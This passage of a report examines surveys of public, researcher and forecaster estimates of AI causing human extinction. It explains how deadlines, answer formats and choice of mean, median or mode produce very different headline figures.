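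Trippenbach and colleagues also offer psychological reasons, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have lived through. Their message test did not measure any of these. Avoidance of death reminders is a doubtful explanation for AI in particular, because nuclear war is at least as strong a reminder of death and tops most of the lists. They respond that people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but this attributes the difference mainly to experience rather than fear of death.

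The evidence is weakest for the idea that people ignore the risk because they feel nothing can be done. Rethink Priorities suggested a version of this idea, that people may dwell on job losses because they can at least plan for them. But majorities want contingency plans and regulation, which would be odd if they thought the outcome was fixed. They may doubt that anyone will carry out such measures competently. In a separate British study reported by YouGov in 2023, 68% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

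## Numerical estimates from the public and from experts

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 and 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities put the share giving that answer at 66%. In June it asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100 instead, and the public looked far more worried. It estimated that only 13% would put the chance at zero, while half would put it at 15% or more.

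The later deadline explains part of the change. But many people who would call an event "not at all likely" probably write down 5 or 10 when they have to give a number. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A journalist had asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put the chance at about 15%.

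### One poll, three averages

The June poll had a median of 15%, a mean of 26% and a commonest answer of about 1%. A small invented sample shows how one set of answers can produce such different figures. Suppose nine people answer 1, 1, 1, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 80%. The mode, or commonest answer, is 1%. The median, the middle answer when all nine stand in order, is 15%. The mean is the total divided by nine:

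The mean of the nine estimates (1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%) is about 23%.

Only three of the nine people gave an answer above the mean of 23%. If the highest answer rose from 80% to 100%, the mean would rise to 25%, but the other two figures, 1% and 15%, would not change. A newspaper could truthfully report any of the three as the group's estimate of the risk. For this reason, Rethink Priorities recommended showing the full distribution of answers.

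Careless answers also distort the mean most. Some people write 50% to say that they have no idea, and if a tenth of a sample does this, those answers alone contribute 5 points to the mean. Mistakes by people who think the risk is tiny mostly raise the mean, because nobody can answer below 0%. A few extreme answers barely affect the median, but a habit that most respondents share, such as rounding to 5 or 10, can distort it. On a slider that moves in whole percentage points, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 must choose between 0% and 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

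### Britain's 9%

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports a Public First poll that asked 2,003 British adults in March 2023 for the probability that advanced AI could cause human extinction within a hundred years. Of those who expressed an opinion, around half said it was below 1 in 100, and 27% said it was at least 10%. PauseAI lists a Public First poll in which people in Britain "think there's a 9% probability" that AI will cause human extinction, but the original write-up gives no such average.

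The 9% could still be a true mean, calculated from more detailed results. If the 27% gave an average estimate of about 30%, they would add 8 points to the mean, and the other respondents could easily add the ninth. But the median in the same poll must have been close to 1%, so the 9% mostly reflects the estimates of a pessimistic quarter of respondents. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) reports an unrelated 9%, the share of British adults who named AI unprompted.

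Public First asked people who thought extinction from AI was highly unlikely why they thought so. Only 12% doubted that anyone would develop advanced AI within the century, while 61% said that other things were more likely to destroy civilisation, which doesn't mean that AI is safe.

A year later, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), also in *What does the public think about AI?*, reported that 24% of British adults saw a greater than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing extinction within 100 years. The share in 2023 was 21% of all respondents, but that question was about "advanced AI" and the figure included answers of exactly 10%, so the difference isn't evidence of a rise.

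The 2024 poll is more useful for its comparison with asteroids. About 14% of British adults gave an asteroid more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction, compared with 24% for AI. The impact that killed off the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. If such impacts happen about that often, the chance of one in a given century is roughly 1 in 660,000. On that basis, the 14% overestimated the risk by a factor of tens of thousands, and some of the 24% were probably using numbers just as loosely.

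The national polls of 2025 and 2026 described above asked for answers in words, so they can't show whether the public's numerical estimates have changed since.

### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

The best evidence on answer formats is a by-product of a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) to estimate the risk of various catastrophes. For comparison, it put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

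The researchers then asked the same people again using a different form, which listed the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the new estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower.

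This experiment changed both the format and the examples, and either could have caused much of the effect. Odds let people express a tiny chance easily, by adding zeros. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people also generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", so someone who wants to convey a small risk may choose a larger X in "1 in X". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest remaining number. Those people may have had no number in mind and just meant "very unlikely". To separate the two causes, researchers could pair percentages with rare events and odds with common ones.

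Karger leans towards giving people examples, because daily life offers little practice with one-in-a-million events, but he says that nobody yet knows which method works best. In the interview he tried this on Rodriguez, who guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez revised this to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. One good guess is weak evidence, but researchers can repeat the exercise on many questions with known answers to see which format produces the most accurate estimates. It is harder to tell whether that format would also improve estimates of extinction risk, for which there are no statistics.

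The answers given as odds aren't obviously better. If the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, then nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and everything else combined would be less likely to cause human extinction than a particular newborn is to become president. Few people who worry about nuclear war would accept that if someone explained it to them.

### Researchers and forecasters

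In 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers to date, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Each participant got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, with no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as a minority with high estimates again raised the mean. Another added "within the next 100 years", and the mean answer was 14.4%.

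The remaining version asked about humans' *inability to control* advanced AI causing the same outcome. PauseAI reports means from 14% to 19.4%, so this version must have produced the 19.4%. That looks like the conjunction fallacy, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered each version, though, so chance may explain some of the gap.

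The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also depended on the question's wording. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports a range of 37.8% to 51.4%. For the wording that produced the highest share, the median estimate was therefore at least 10%, compared with the usual headline figure of 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament asked only about extinction. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause it by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

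A more recent estimate comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. Its March 2026 estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. However, more study doesn't necessarily bring agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half of whom considered AI a serious threat and half of whom were sceptical, spend roughly 50 to 100 hours on the question. The concerned group estimated a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and the sceptics 0.1%, and the two groups hardly converged.

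The two groups' estimates, which had differed by a factor of 250, were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a broader outcome. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of either extinction or a disaster that killed at least half of humanity within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

### Individual p(doom) figures

Most of the estimates that reached the public in September 2026 came from individuals, and news reports often listed them together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment team at Anthropic, as putting the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really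 badly".

Amodei's number is the highest of the three, but it covers the mildest outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of his, a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Many people could survive such a catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is arguably the most alarming because of its deadline. If every decade carried a 10% risk, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be more than 50%, although Hubinger may think most of the danger lies in the next few years.

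Longer lists also mix estimates of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and 10–20% for Hinton. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another AI researcher. Averaging such a list would be pointless because it includes only well-known people who have publicly given a number.

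Some of these figures may be shorthand rather than calculations. Axios pointed out that within an AI lab, "10%" can mean enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

### How a Harvard audience reached 70%

A 2026 survey of people at a Harvard University event found far higher estimates than any of the national polls. On 11 March, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk there and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

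Most of the gap between this audience and AI researchers existed before Soares spoke. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate on arrival was already ten times the researchers' 5%. They also answered a different question, which used the AI Impacts wording but told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone might put the risk at 60% under that assumption and 10% if governments step in, and think the two cases equally likely. That person's overall estimate would be 35%, but their correct answer to the Harvard question would be 60%.

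Respondents at the event picked one of seven ranges, and the 70% figure is the midpoint of "60–80%". Five of the seven ranges lay above 20%, while the lowest covered both a one-in-a-million risk and a 4% risk. The ranges also exaggerate the effect of the talk, because the median can move only by a whole range at a time. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

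The talk seemed to persuade some newcomers. Of the 15 attendees who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

### Is the public more worried than the experts?

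| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Extinction | 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| Dupont and colleagues, March 2023 | 2,003 UK adults | Extinction | 100 years | About 1% | Perhaps 9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 912 college graduates | Extinction | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
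| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |

Whether AI researchers seem more or less worried than the public depends on the poll used for comparison. The researchers' median estimate was a third of that of Rethink Priorities' respondents, even though the researchers' question covered more outcomes and had no deadline, both of which should have raised their estimate. But 38–51% of researchers put the risk from AI at 10% or more, compared with only about a quarter of Britons with an opinion in Public First's poll.

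Britons and Americans are unlikely to differ by a factor of 15 in their estimates of this risk. Some of Public First's answer options were below 1%, which may have made answers that low seem reasonable. Rethink Priorities had shown its respondents the CAIS statement in the same short survey.

The fairest comparison is within the Forecasting Research Institute's work, where everyone estimated the same outcome by the same date. The graduates' estimate of 2% falls between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

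The public and experts may give similar estimates because they have weighed roughly the same considerations and concluded that extinction is unlikely but still likely enough to worry about. Alternatively, both groups may find small probabilities hard to state, and write "a few percent" when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a reason to expect experts to have this difficulty too. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory.

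The superforecasters' answers are some evidence for the second reading, since they have the most practice with probabilities and gave by far the lowest median of the three groups. But they may also know less about AI. Giving the experts the "1 in X" form would test this directly, but the institute had not done so when Karger spoke in 2024. If the experts' median also fell to one in many millions, that would suggest the format had produced their earlier answer of a few percent. If it stayed at about 1 in 33, it would be nearly a million times higher than the median of the graduates who filled in the same form, and the public and experts would agree only when asked for percentages.
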